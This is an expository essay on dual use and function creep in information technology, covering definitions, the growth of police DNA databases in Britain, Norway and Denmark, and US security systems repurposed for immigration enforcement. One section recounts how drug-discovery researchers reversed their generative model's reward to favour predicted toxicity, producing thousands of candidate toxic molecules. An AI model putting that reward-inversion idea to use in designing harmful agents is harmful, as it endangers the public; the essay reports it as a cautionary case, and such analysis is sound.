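# Dual-use research and function creep in information technology

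## What dual use and function creep mean

Dual use is the capacity of knowledge, a technology or an artefact to serve both beneficial and harmful ends or, in an older sense, both civilian and military ones. Function creep is the gradual, contestable extension of a data-processing system beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Both terms describe work that someone began for a good, or at least innocent, reason and that others later turned to harm. Both therefore raise the ethical question of how far the original maker is responsible for what the others did.

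Nuclear physics is the standard example of dual use because it led to both power stations and bombs. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz illustrates function creep with a system that controls workers' entry to company grounds, which the employer later uses to track attendance or detect who is wearing a face mask.

To illustrate dual use, suppose Ines, a computer scientist at a university, publishes a method for detecting people in images, along with its code, so that rescue teams can find missing hikers in drone footage. The same method will also find people in footage from a street camera or a military aircraft, though she didn't want it used that way. To illustrate function creep, suppose a city hires Paul, a software engineer, to build a database of passengers' bus journeys. Its only stated purpose is to refund passengers when a bus runs late, and Paul doesn't want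 it used for anything else. Three years later, the transport office searches the records for fare-dodgers, and then the police begin to ask where particular passengers have been.

### The two senses of dual use

The civilian and military sense of "dual use" came first. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) traces public concern to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme behind both nuclear energy and the atomic bomb. According to *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024), the term arose in export control, not science, as a label for goods that firms made mainly for civilian customers but that an army could also use. The European Union's 2021 regulation still takes this approach, covering items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, as well as anything that can help make or deliver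 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris) points out that such definitions, which American export rules share, rest on the technology's inherent characteristics. An official can therefore apply them by establishing that an army could use the item, without judging whether a use is good.

The resulting category is very wide. Norwegian law includes the scanning electron microscope because it can help in studying the alloys of centrifuges that enrich material for nuclear weapons. These microscopes have been on sale since the 1960s and are used in laboratories all over the world. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how a district court sentenced a professor to eight months in prison after he welcomed four Iranian doctoral candidates to a laboratory where they had access to one.

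The sense of "dual use" that contrasts beneficial and harmful uses comes from the life sciences. Biologists had worried about their own techniques since the 1970s, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California proposed a moratorium on genetic engineering. But in a 2018 letter published under the title *Limits of Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology, a professor of ethics at the University of Pennsylvania dates the term's change in meaning to about 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently created a mousepox virus with 100 per cent lethality. The anthrax attacks in the United States that year turned the debate towards bioterrorism. By 2004 the US National Research Council, in a report that Harris quotes, was describing the dilemma as one of technologies that serve "human betterment" but that terrorists can also misuse.

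Harmful uses and military uses are different categories, so the newer sense of dual use is more than a moral restatement of the older one. The letter gives two good examples. A virus that kills everyone it infects has an obvious malign use, which might appeal to an apocalyptic cult, but a doubtful military one, since no army could control it after release. A drug that relieves post-traumatic stress in soldiers has a military use that does people good. Ines's method could also be used in both ways. An army could use it to find its own lost soldiers, which is military and benign, while a police force could use it to pick out demonstrators, which is civilian and, on most views, harmful. For questions of responsibility, the newer sense is the one that matters, because it concerns harm rather than who the customer is.

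A weakness of this definition is that almost everything qualifies as dual use. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives, which account for at least half of knife crimes, though it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Other writers have narrowed the concept differently, and their choices determine which researchers can be held responsible.

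### What the World Health Organization and Forge include

Dual-use research of concern is the narrower concept with the most official backing. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines it as research for peaceful and beneficial purposes that someone could easily misapply to do harm "with no, or only minor, modification". A shorter WHO definition from 2020 described research intended "to provide a clear benefit". In February 2026, WHO published *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* to help governments and laboratories apply the framework.

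The definition has two main conditions. The research must have a good purpose, which excludes a weapons programme however dangerous its results. The result must also need little further development before it could cause harm, which excludes a finding that would need ten more years of work. The definition covers information as well as products, and the harm need not involve a weapon. However, it lists only harms to the environment, agriculture and the health of people, animals and plants, not loss of privacy or political freedom. WHO adds that the principles behind its account apply to other sciences, and a separate page, *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*, names information technology as a field whose misuse can endanger public health. Ines's code meets both conditions, since it will run on almost any footage without change. It is much less clear whether WHO's list of harms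 covers what a secret police force would do with the code.

John Forge, a philosopher at Sydney University, defines dual use in terms of weapons. His paper *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (published online in 2009 and in print in 2010) counts an item as dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or if there is a sufficiently great threat that someone will put it into an improvised weapon. In both cases, weapons development must not be the item's intended or primary purpose.

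"Item" here covers research, the technology it produces, and the physical artefacts produced by that technology. Forge's example of a technology is a technique for spraying bacteria a few microns across, which foresters use against gypsy moths and which would spray anthrax equally well. His example of an artefact is ammonium nitrate, which is used as a fertiliser and in home-made bombs. The distinction between risk and threat follows from this range of items. A threat exists where a group intends the bad use, and for improvised weapons Forge thinks some such group must exist. For research findings, he thinks it is enough that they have some likelihood of being used in weapon design, whoever the designer may be.

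A bare possibility of misuse does not make something dual use, or the category would be unmanageably large. Nails and batteries are excluded because nobody can control their supply. Nuclear waste and stocks of anthrax are dangerous enough to need guarding, but they are excluded because they have no good use. Classification also varies with time and place. Forge observes that the threat of car bombs in Northern Ireland is lower than it once was, and that there is presumably none in Iceland. Scissors are dual use only between the airport security gate and the baggage claim. Forge acknowledges that his scheme presupposes a set of values. He counts every innovation in weaponry as a bad use, even by a friendly state in its own defence, and calls this an "unargued assumption".

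Forge's definition ties dual use to weapons, which suits chemistry and microbiology better than computing. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, in *Creative Uses of IT*, object that it leaves out technology that causes harm without being a weapon, and that it does not separate civilian from military settings, since improvised weapons turn up in both. The first objection is the serious one. On Forge's account, Ines's work is dual use if an air force builds her method into a targeting system, but not if a government uses it to follow dissidents from camera to camera, even though they may be imprisoned as a result.

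In language technology, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use in *Thorny Roses* as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent. This definition does not require a weapon. The researchers had first surveyed people in their field about a draft. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 56 per cent agreed with the draft, though most respondents found it too vague and asked what "harmful" meant. The researchers then defined harm as violence but not "sanction", which is violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a legal penalty. This leaves a gap for government surveillance, which was among the harms respondents named most often, because governments usually regard their own surveillance as justified.

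These disagreements reflect different views of what makes a thing dual use. Hähnel distinguishes a determinist view (its inherent properties), a contextualist one (the social setting in which people use it) and an intentionalist one (the aims of whoever uses it). WHO's emphasis on ease of misapplication leans towards the first, Forge's on risks and threats towards the second, and Kaffee and colleagues' on malice towards the third. On the contextualist view, Ines's paper can become dual use five years after publication, without any further action by her, because a new group has acquired the will and the means to abuse it.

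### Whether information technology is too general to count

Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, argues in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* that information technology as such is not dual use. He compares it to physics and biology, which nobody would call dual-use technologies as a whole, because each has a vast range of applications and only some of them cause concern. Information technology includes pencils and walkie-talkies, and the public does not worry that criminals use both. Lin adds that programming, like writing, is a general medium for expressing thought, and that meaningful governance of such a medium is hard to imagine.

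He does not extend this to everything that programmers make. He considers cyber weapons, which are programs designed to damage or disrupt a computer system or extract secrets from it, to be dual use. A program that defeats encryption can help a thief or police with proper authority, and defenders need offensive tools to test their own systems. He also leaves open whether particular areas of computing research make such weapons easier to build.

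Riebe and colleagues reply that information technology can be dual use in both senses, and they discuss encryption, intrusion software and artificial intelligence as cases. Lin puts computing on the same footing as physics and biology, though Riebe and colleagues present him as setting it apart from those fields and chemistry. The dispute is therefore about the level at which one applies the dual-use label, rather than the special nature of computers. Grinbaum and Adomaitis make the better reply that nothing in the standard definition of dual-use research of concern would exclude information technology or AI. They add that generality makes the problem worse, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, serve so many purposes that their risks are harder to predict than those of ordinary software.

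Lin is right about whole fields, but this settles little because people are responsible for particular papers, programs and databases, not for all of computer science. A method for detecting people in images is much more specific than a pencil. The hard cases lie in between. The maker of a faster way to train image classifiers in general, for example, can say almost nothing about who will use it or why. Generality does affect what anyone can do about misuse. Harris's *Concluding Observations* borrows a spectrum from a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, running from nuclear weapons, whose spread is easiest to restrain, through biological weapons to cyber weapons. These differences in how far governance can work are a matter of degree and do not change what counts as dual use.

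### Function creep

Dual use has had too many definitions, while function creep went undefined for a long time. Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) notes in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise some database or technology, but no one had written a paper on the concept. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

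"Proper activity" is what a system is for, as distinct from what it can do. A course page from Utrecht University, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. The police could have used Paul's database to look up a passenger's movements from its first day. When they started asking, the database's accepted function expanded, though its capabilities stayed the same. A clerk who looks up a former partner's journeys one evening has abused the database without causing function creep, since nobody thereafter regards such searches as part of its function. Someone has to decide what counts as proper, a difficulty the Utrecht page also raises.

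A change is "imperceptibly transformative" when it is a change of kind but goes unnoticed as one. If the city extends refunds from buses to trams, the database grows, but this is not function creep because the kind of use stays the same. A change of kind usually escapes notice because it happens in steps that each look like more of the same. In Koops's terms, it appears linear but is not. The office that pays refunds starts using the same records to check for fare-dodgers, then to help the police with a theft on a bus, and then with a theft elsewhere. By the end, the city has a means of tracking its residents, though it never decided to have one. If the city council openly voted to create such a system, the change would be transformative but not imperceptible, so it would not be function creep, however objectionable it was.

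"Contestable" is weaker than "wrong", since the new function may turn out to be defensible. The word "therewith" makes the change contestable because of what precedes it: the change was one of kind but passed as routine, so people who had grounds to dispute it never got the chance. Calling a change function creep therefore implies that someone should justify it. Kornweitz reports that Koops advises those who run a system that has crept to argue why the change fits the system's purpose and, where needed, to make it more acceptable.

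This also explains the choice of word. Engineers add functions to systems all the time, and people usually call that innovation. "Creep" is pejorative and suggests something slow, stealthy and uncanny. In an earlier version of the paper, Koops attributes the difference to a lack of acknowledgement. People say "creep" when a change worries them and those responsible have not recognised it as a transformation that needs discussion. By using the word, they point to a break where others see continuity, and they call for the missing debate. Reverse adaptation, a related idea that Koops examines, helps to explain why the break is easy to miss. It is the tendency of people to adjust their ends to the means they have. For example, officials who hold a record of every journey begin to find questions that it can answer.

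Kornweitz thinks this picture is misleading. He argues that face recognition and similar systems are "built to be repurposed", and that the possibility of new functions is one of their core features. In his view, the term "creep" wrongly implies that designers normally have control and that repurposing is an aberration, when it is the "modus operandi" of any algorithmic system. He adds that whoever holds power defines a system's purpose, and therefore which uses count as deviations from it. His main example is the World Food Programme, the United Nations food-aid agency, which holds biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. When the agency announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence world, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies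 and retaliate. The agency said Palantir had no access to the data. The mere possibility of a new function had put people in danger, even though no function had changed.

The Syrian case shows that a system can endanger people through uses that nobody has adopted. It is weaker as a counterexample to Koops's definition, because one can just as well conclude that the case was not function creep. The frequency of function creep doesn't count against the definition either, since the definition doesn't require it to be rare, and a common change can still deserve a debate it never got. Kornweitz's point about power is harder to answer. If the city alone decides what its database is for, it can rewrite the statement of purpose so that no new use counts as function creep.

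*Position* (2026), a paper on software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, acknowledges that someone might retrain such a model to identify faces. But it argues that the risk of function creep "applies to any neural network", and so is no reason to class age estimators in particular as biometric systems. Kornweitz, by contrast, thinks that because repurposing is so widespread, people should expect it and look for it. These conclusions can both be right, since the first is about how the law should classify a model and the second is about how far its makers can claim to be surprised when it is repurposed.

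### How the two concepts differ, and what lies outside them

In dual use, the technology itself may stay the same while the user and the aim change. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic will help both a chemist who wants to avoid them and a poisoner who wants to find them. In function creep, the accepted purpose of a working system changes, often along with its data and the list of people who may consult it. The two also differ in who is responsible for the new use. Strangers take up Ines's method and need not tell her what they are doing with it. The owner of Paul's database, or authorities with a legal claim on it, can change its purpose, as governments in Britain and Norway did when they widened the purposes of DNA databases in the name of security.

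Function creep is slower than the misuse of published research can be, and there are more chances to stop it. Misusing a published result can take only one decision by one group, and after publication the author has little say. Forge notes that if an attempt to control the supply of an artefact fails once, later attempts can still succeed, but knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot be withdrawn once it is out. Ines's best opportunity to prevent misuse therefore comes before she publishes. Function creep takes months or years, and at every step somebody with authority over the system could refuse. Paul may be one of those people if he still maintains the database when the first request arrives, but the request will be small and reasonable, and refusing it will look pedantic.

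The line between dual use and function creep is not sharp. In *Position*'s terms, the retrained age estimator is function creep, but an outsider who takes a copy of a model and deliberately repurposes it fits the pattern of dual use much better. The two can also occur together, as when a city adopts Ines's method to count pedestrians at crossings and, over several budgets, gradually expands its use to tracking them to their homes.

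Accidents are neither dual use nor function creep. WHO defines an accident as an unintended occurrence that results in harm, and groups accidents with deliberate misuse as "biorisk". Some writers extend dual use to cover both; Harris cites a University of Maryland proposal for overseeing research that could do harm either inadvertently or through malfeasance. That may suit a laboratory inspector, who must prevent leaks as well as thefts, but it blurs the main issue in an inquiry into responsibility, because nobody chooses the harmful use in an accident. Lin describes a clear example from computing, the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris released a program that he meant to copy itself once onto each machine it reached. An error made it copy itself many times, and it crashed around 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. Morris's own mistake caused the harm, without anyone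 else misusing the program.

Other unintended consequences arise when a system does its intended job but has bad side effects. Kaffee and colleagues exclude these from dual use, and give the example of translation software that reproduces prejudices about men and women. Kornweitz describes a medical system that scored patients' health risks by what their care had cost. Its function never changed, but because less money goes to the care of Black patients, it rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. A system can also change in character without acquiring a new function. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) calls it drift when a welfare system keeps its overall role but the way it performs that role shifts steadily in one direction.

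Ines and Paul could also do harm in these ways, and neither could blame it on someone else's decision. Her method might miss people in dark clothing, so that a rescue drone flies past a hiker it should have found. He might misconfigure a server and expose every passenger's journeys on the internet.

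## How beneficial technologies acquire harmful uses

Function creep is easiest to follow in police DNA databases because nearly every extension needed a new law or official guideline, which can be dated. In *It all happened so slowly*, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) mainly studied Norway's database. They also looked at the database of England and Wales, which had a reputation as the world's leader, for signs of where others might be heading. They use "function creep" more broadly than Koops does, to mean any change in how people use a technology, especially added uses.

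These databases store DNA profiles, which are strings of numbers that a laboratory derives from a person's cells. Police compare these profiles with those from blood, semen or skin found at crime scenes. A profile identifies a person and shows their sex, and comparing two profiles can reveal kinship. A profile does not reveal looks or health, but the sample it came from contains the person's whole genome.

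### Britain: from offenders to suspects

The National DNA Database opened in England and Wales in 1995, but its rules grew out of a police powers Act that Parliament passed in 1984, before detectives used DNA. The Human Genetics Commission, then the British government's advisory body on genetics, traced this history in a November 2009 report. Under the original Act, police could take a sample such as hair without consent only if they reasonably suspected the person of a serious crime like murder or rape and a senior officer authorised it. If no conviction followed, they had to destroy the sample and any information from it.

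Britain's DNA database was originally intended partly to protect the innocent. In the 1980s, cases such as those of the Birmingham Six and the Guildford Four, who went to prison for bombings they had not committed, brought heavy criticism of forensic science. A committee of MPs recommended a DNA index in 1989 to make forensic science more reliable. In 1993, a royal commission set out what a database would need. It recommended that police be able to take mouth swabs without consent, that assault and burglary count as serious offences, and that officers be able to take a sample even if it would not help the current investigation.

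Parliament granted these powers in 1994 and went further, letting police take a swab when investigating any "recordable" offence, a category that includes crimes punishable by prison but also drunkenness, begging and nuisance calls. The database that opened the next year therefore covered a wide range of crimes, but it was still a database of offenders because the police had to remove anyone who was not convicted.

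Parliament then expanded the DNA database in three more steps. In 1997, it let police take samples from prisoners whose convictions for serious and sexual offences predated the new powers, and from people in detention after an acquittal on grounds of insanity. In 2000, an official inspection found that police might be holding as many as 50,000 profiles that the law required them to destroy. Parliament responded in 2001 by letting police keep and search the profiles of people without a conviction. By then the declared aim was to enlarge the database by keeping every sample that police had lawfully obtained. In 2003, police gained the power to take and keep a profile from anyone they arrested for a recordable offence, so one officer's reasonable suspicion was enough to put a person on the database permanently. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Keeping the right people on the DNA database?*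 put the resulting growth at roughly one new profile a minute.

The reason for these steps was that some people who come to police attention once will commit other crimes, or have already done so. The goal was to hold the profiles of "virtually the entire criminally active population". The Commission accepted that there was criminological evidence for the general premise, but pointed out that the criminally active and the previously arrested are different groups, so a database of arrested people will always include some who pose no threat. BBC News' *Police making arrests 'just to gather DNA samples'* (2009) gives a figure of 17,614 offences solved with a DNA match in one year, including 83 killings and 184 rapes. That figure supports having a database, but only weakly supports the changes of 2001 and 2003, because it doesn't separate matches with convicted offenders, whom the 1995 rules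 already covered, from matches with people who had never been convicted.

The Commission said that the use of DNA had moved "from confirming or attenuating suspicion to producing suspects". Detectives had once tested a person they already suspected, but they could now begin with a stain and search everyone on file. Whether this was function creep is debatable, since Parliament voted for every step in public. Most of the steps changed who was in the database, and one could argue that its function stayed the same. But Parliament never decided whether the country should have a permanent register of suspects. The Commission found that Parliament and ministers had made most of these choices without open debate about what the database was for, and that the one thorough debate on the core legislation took place in 1984, when nobody had forensic DNA in mind.

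Critics objected that people whom the police had never charged stayed on file, and that getting off it was very hard because guidance from chief police officers told forces to refuse a first request automatically. Volunteers who agreed to general retention could not later withdraw their consent. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UK police arresting people 'just for the DNA'* (2009), the Commission reported that the database held more than three-quarters of black men aged 18 to 35. A retired police superintendent also told the Commission that officers routinely made arrests to obtain DNA. Police chiefs called this "plainly wrong", and one officer's testimony is not enough to show how common the practice was. The racial imbalance is better evidence of harm because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A group that police arrest more often will make up more of the database, and its members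 will then come up in more searches.

Alec Jeffreys, the geneticist who developed DNA fingerprinting, was one of the critics. Shostack's *Invade Privacy in Haste, Repent at Leisure* quotes a press report of a BBC radio interview in which Jeffreys complained of "mission creep" and recalled that the police DNA database was originally meant for criminals. His invention had worked as he hoped, but he had no more say than any other citizen over whose DNA the police kept.

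The expansion reversed for a time. In December 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's "blanket and indiscriminate" retention of DNA profiles, and Parliament then passed the Protection of Freedoms Act. In *Was this an ending?*, Skinner and Wienroth describe how officials oversaw the destruction of about 7.75 million samples and the deletion of about 1.77 million profiles between December 2012 and September 2013. They argue that the purge helped secure the database's future by making it easier to defend. Its later growth fits that reading. The database held about five million profiles in 2009, some of them duplicates, and covered 6,031,139 people in March 2024, according to the Home Office's *Forensic Information Databases annual report 2023 to 2024*.

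### Norway and Denmark

Norway set up its DNA register in 1998 to fight serious crime, according to Sundar's *DNA-register til bruk i straffesaker* in the Norwegian medical association's journal. It covered people convicted of sexual offences, bodily harm, robbery, extortion and crimes that endangered the public. In 2007 the justice minister, Knut Storberget, predicted a "DNA revolution". In September 2008 a new law expanded the register considerably by allowing police to include anyone punished for an offence that could carry a prison sentence.

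Stortinget's committee report on the bill to expand Norway's DNA register, *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om lov om endringer i straffeprosessloven (utvidelse av DNA-registeret)*, sets out the justice ministry's reasons. The ministry argued that DNA solves crimes and clears innocent people, and that a DNA profile is much like a fingerprint because it serves only to identify someone. It wanted to drop the requirements that a sample be relevant to the case and not be a disproportionate intrusion. It also proposed putting broad powers in the law and narrower limits in regulations, partly so that the register could grow gradually.

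The ministry considered privacy in the document in which it argued for a large expansion. It refused to register people who were merely facing charges, because doing so would hardly help investigations, though it promised to reconsider if a need appeared. It also refused to keep the biological samples once a laboratory had produced the profile, partly because it foresaw the risk of function creep, since a future parliament could allow other uses of them.

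The threshold for registration fell again in 2013. The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2019-1226-A* (2019) cites a decision by the Director of Public Prosecutions which says that the guidelines issued that year set a somewhat lower bar than those of 2008. In that case the court upheld, by four votes to one, the registration of a person convicted of a tax offence. The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2020-2372-A* (2020) concerned a less serious offence. A man had received 18 days in prison and a fine for attempted drink-driving, and the judges unanimously allowed the police to keep his profile. Under the regulations it can stay on file until five years after his death. The court conceded that the threshold was "rather low" but thought that the possibility of deletion made up for it. By September 2020 the police had recorded only two requests for deletion.

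Norway's clearest change of function came in 2018, when the Supreme Court, over a dissent, allowed a police DNA profile to be used to settle a paternity case. The law reserves the register for criminal justice. A court could have compelled the man to give a sample, but he had moved abroad and nobody knew his address. The 2020 judgment treats this as a very specific exception, and the justice ministry has since proposed to forbid even that. The ministry's earlier precaution of destroying the samples protects people from a search of their whole genome, but the numbers that remain in the profile are enough to establish paternity.

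The evidence for the benefits was mixed. Dahl's doctoral thesis, *DNA* (2009), found that "persuasive but faulty statistics" played an important role when politicians first considered DNA databases. *En god og en dårlig nyhet*, a later study of Norwegian police records, examined high-volume crime after the reform. Police solved 8 per cent of all such cases, 44 per cent of those with a DNA profile and 81 per cent of those in which the profile matched a registered person. The study concludes that DNA raises the detection rate. But the gap exaggerates the effect if the thieves who leave traces are also careless in other ways, or if police look for DNA mainly in cases they already expect to solve.

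Danish police used a DNA database to investigate burglaries before the law was extended to cover that use. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes how parliament created the database in 2000 for investigating crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, after six years of debate in which nobody mentioned burglary. That autumn, police on the island of Bornholm, facing a wave of break-ins, noticed a loophole. They could not register burglars, but they could register unidentified traces from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could extract a profile from saliva on cigarette ends and bottles, which burglars often left behind. Officers stored these traces and compared them with a blood sample from anyone facing a burglary charge. Early in 2001, one suspect matched four traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft.

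Other forces copied the method, and police in Copenhagen adapted it to raids on cannabis markets. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries far outnumbered all others combined. In 2005, Parliament legalised registering burglars and most other suspects facing a possible prison sentence. By then, refusing would have meant taking away a tool that police across the country used every day, which is much harder for a politician than declining to create one.

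### American security systems and immigration enforcement

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that intelligence and police agencies had each held pieces of information that might have exposed the plot, so the government set out to link its data. It also abolished the old immigration service and moved its work into the new Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies. The Migration Policy Institute's *From Counterterrorism to Immigration Enforcement* (2026) argues that the Trump administration now uses the tools of that period for routine immigration enforcement.

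Starting in 2002, the US National Security Entry-Exit Registration System required male foreigners aged 16 and over from 25 countries, 24 of them with Muslim majorities, to give biometric data on arrival and report to immigration officials in person. Its declared purpose was to find terrorists, but almost from the start the authorities used it for immigration enforcement, and they put more than 13,000 of the men who registered into deportation proceedings. The government stopped using the system in 2011 and abolished its rules in December 2016.

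The US immigration service started what is now the Department of Homeland Security's fingerprint repository in 1994 to recognise people it had already caught at the border. After 2001, the government also used it to check foreign visitors for links to terrorism. In 2008, a programme called Secure Communities began sending it the fingerprints of people booked into local jails, so an arrest for any offence could lead to an immigration check. Sharma (2026) reports in *Ordinary Origins* that the repository holds more than 290 million identities and processes nearly 350,000 queries a day, some of them from state and local police.

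Face recognition in the United States has spread from border checks to immigration enforcement inside the country. Congress pressed for biometric checks on travellers after 2001, and border officers now compare travellers' faces with stored photographs. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, had given its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app uses the border system to identify people whom officers meet elsewhere.

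The administration's justification is that immigration enforcement is a matter of national security. In January 2025, the president ordered agencies to screen foreigners as thoroughly as possible, including those already in the country, to protect Americans from terrorism and other threats. In March 2025, he ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" on the grounds that they hide waste and fraud. The government had adopted the same remedy in 2001 for a different reason. The Department defends Mobile Fortify as a lawful way to verify identity and immigration status.

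Critics reply that systems justified by an exceptional threat are now used routinely. Sharma writes that data-sharing arrangements built for security quietly became the infrastructure of automated immigration enforcement. The Migration Policy Institute describes officials examining foreigners' social media and perceived ideology, and linking large stores of data to find, track and deport people. It calls the result "something resembling a domestic intelligence apparatus" and says it has growing consequences for American citizens too.

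The history of these systems makes some of the new uses easier for the government to defend than others. The fingerprint repository began as an immigration tool, so an official who uses it to find someone who has overstayed a visa is arguably returning it to its original function. The government cannot make that argument for the 2002 registration system or the border face checks, which were created because of fear of terrorism. The argument also does not justify the size of the repository, which grew so large because people accepted mass fingerprinting as a defence against attacks like those of 2001. The new uses are contestable in Koops's sense, whether or not they are right.

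### A model for avoiding toxic molecules

The best-documented example of dual-use research in computing comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses machine learning to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a conference about how someone might misuse such methods. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company investigated this question and what it found.

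The company already had a program that proposed new molecules, and separate models that predicted how each one would behave in the body. When searching for drugs, the program rewarded predicted activity against the disease and penalised predicted toxicity. For the conference, the researchers made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data, and many were new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

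The researchers wrote of the invitation that "the thought had never previously struck us." They had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and they associated security worries with laboratories that handle dangerous materials, not with their own work, which was mostly on screens. Even their earlier projects on a deadly virus and on nerve poisons had not alarmed them, and they called themselves naive. Yet Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* notes the harmful task's "eerie resemblance" to the company's daily work.

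The experiment produced only designs with predicted toxicities, and someone would still have to make, store and deliver a molecule to use it as a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the fear of AI-designed agents unreasonable, given how many chemical weapons already exist. This is a good objection to the idea that the program made the world dramatically more dangerous, since a poisoner could already find toxic agents in the historical record. But the experiment still showed that a system built to keep people safe from toxic molecules could search for them after a simple change of aim, a possibility its makers had not noticed.

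The researchers tried to keep their paper from creating another dual-use problem. They withheld details of their method, the Swiss laboratory reviewed the paper before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more details. The paper led to a White House briefing and many invitations from governments and scientific bodies. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive and a co-author, has nonetheless continued to ask in talks whether they should have published it.

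### The mechanisms

In all these cases, reuse is easy. Collecting the fingerprints of 290 million people takes years, but searching them for a new purpose takes seconds. The Norwegian court used an available police profile because the man himself was unavailable. Urbina and colleagues used software they already owned, and anyone could get similar programs. Ines may have spent three years on her method for finding people in images, but a stranger who wants to pick out demonstrators can download the code in a minute.

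Reuse becomes harder, however, when it requires joining separate systems. Bøge and Lauritsen describe how seven European countries agreed in 2005 to let their police search one another's DNA databases, a plan that became EU law in 2008 with a deadline of August 2011. Some member states had no database. Others used different genetic markers, which risked false matches, and much of the software could not exchange data. Five years after the deadline, the network was still only partly working. Incompatible systems can therefore protect people unintentionally, and a policy of removing data silos also removes that protection.

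Small steps are harder to oppose than large ones because people judge each step against the one before it. The Human Genetics Commission describes four conditions in the British Act of 1984: the kind of sample, the seriousness of the offence, the level of suspicion and the grounds for keeping the data. A government that relaxes one can truthfully say that the others remain. After four such changes, none of the original limits may be left, even though nobody proposed abolishing them all. According to Bøge and Lauritsen's summary, Dahl and Sætnan add that the "moral terrain" shifts once a surveillance technology is in place. Practices that would have shocked people at the start become the baseline for the next request.

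An expansion that seems small to legislators can be large for the people it affects. The British change of 2003 added one more category to a list, but it meant that someone whom police arrested by mistake would have a permanent record in the database.

Control of a technology also passes to people who never promised to limit its use. Danish politicians designed a database for murder and sexual assault cases, but police officers on Bornholm used it to look for burglars. The American officials who built counterterrorism systems in 2002 had no authority over how the administration of 2025 would use them. The Norwegian ministry declined to keep samples because a later parliament might use them differently. Published research is an extreme case because every reader can decide how to use it.

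Dahl and Sætnan explain function creep partly by the creativity of users and by "interpretive flexibility", meaning that different groups can see different purposes in the same technology. Bøge and Lauritsen agree that technology does not spread by itself. In their view, someone has to take it up, adapt it and win over enough others, and an expansion stalls when these allies fall out. The word "creep" can obscure this by suggesting a natural process. Each of the changes in Britain, Norway and Denmark depended on a legislature, a court, a ministry or a police force that could have decided otherwise.

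Emergencies lower resistance to measures that people would normally reject. In August 2001, Congress and the public would probably have rejected a proposal to register men from 24 Muslim-majority countries. Fear makes people see more benefit in a new power and take objections to it less seriously, and the power often remains after the fear has passed, as the fingerprint repository did. The contact-tracing systems that governments built in 2020 raised the worry that they too would outlast the emergency. Function creep also happens without an emergency. Britain's database widened from 1994 to 2003 through ordinary criminal justice Acts, and Norway's grew out of optimism about a new technique, helped by bad statistics. On Bornholm, a local run of burglaries led to function creep.

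A last mechanism, found mainly in dual-use research, is that a measure of harm can also serve as a goal. A ranking of molecules from safest to deadliest can be used to find the deadliest as easily as the safest. A program that scans a company's network for security flaws produces a report that helps the company fix them but would also help a thief break in. Because the good and bad uses depend on the same knowledge, the makers can't remove the dangerous ability and keep the safe one. Any improvement in a model's ability to predict harm also makes it more useful to someone who wants to cause it.

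## The view that responsibility lies with the person who misuses a technology

The simplest view of responsibility for misuse is that the person who puts a technology to a harmful use is responsible for the harm, not the person who made it for a good purpose. If police use Ines's code to pick out demonstrators, the police are to blame. People who hold this view argue that tools are neutral, that nobody should answer for what they never intended, that someone else's free choice separates the maker from the result, and that research needs freedom. The view could hold even if some of these arguments fail, so its critics have to answer each one.

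### Whether artefacts and knowledge are neutral

The value-neutrality thesis is the claim that technology is in itself neither good nor bad. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates it with a knife, which someone can use to murder an innocent person or to peel an apple for a starving one. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, observes that people often present the thesis as obvious. He quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who points out that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, and few have argued for it at length.

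Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, is the main exception. In "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014), he defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. He argues that if artefacts contained values, people would be able to observe them, and people can't. When he looks at roads and bridges, he sees bricks and pavement, and he asks "where are the values – do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He concludes that artefacts cannot embody values.

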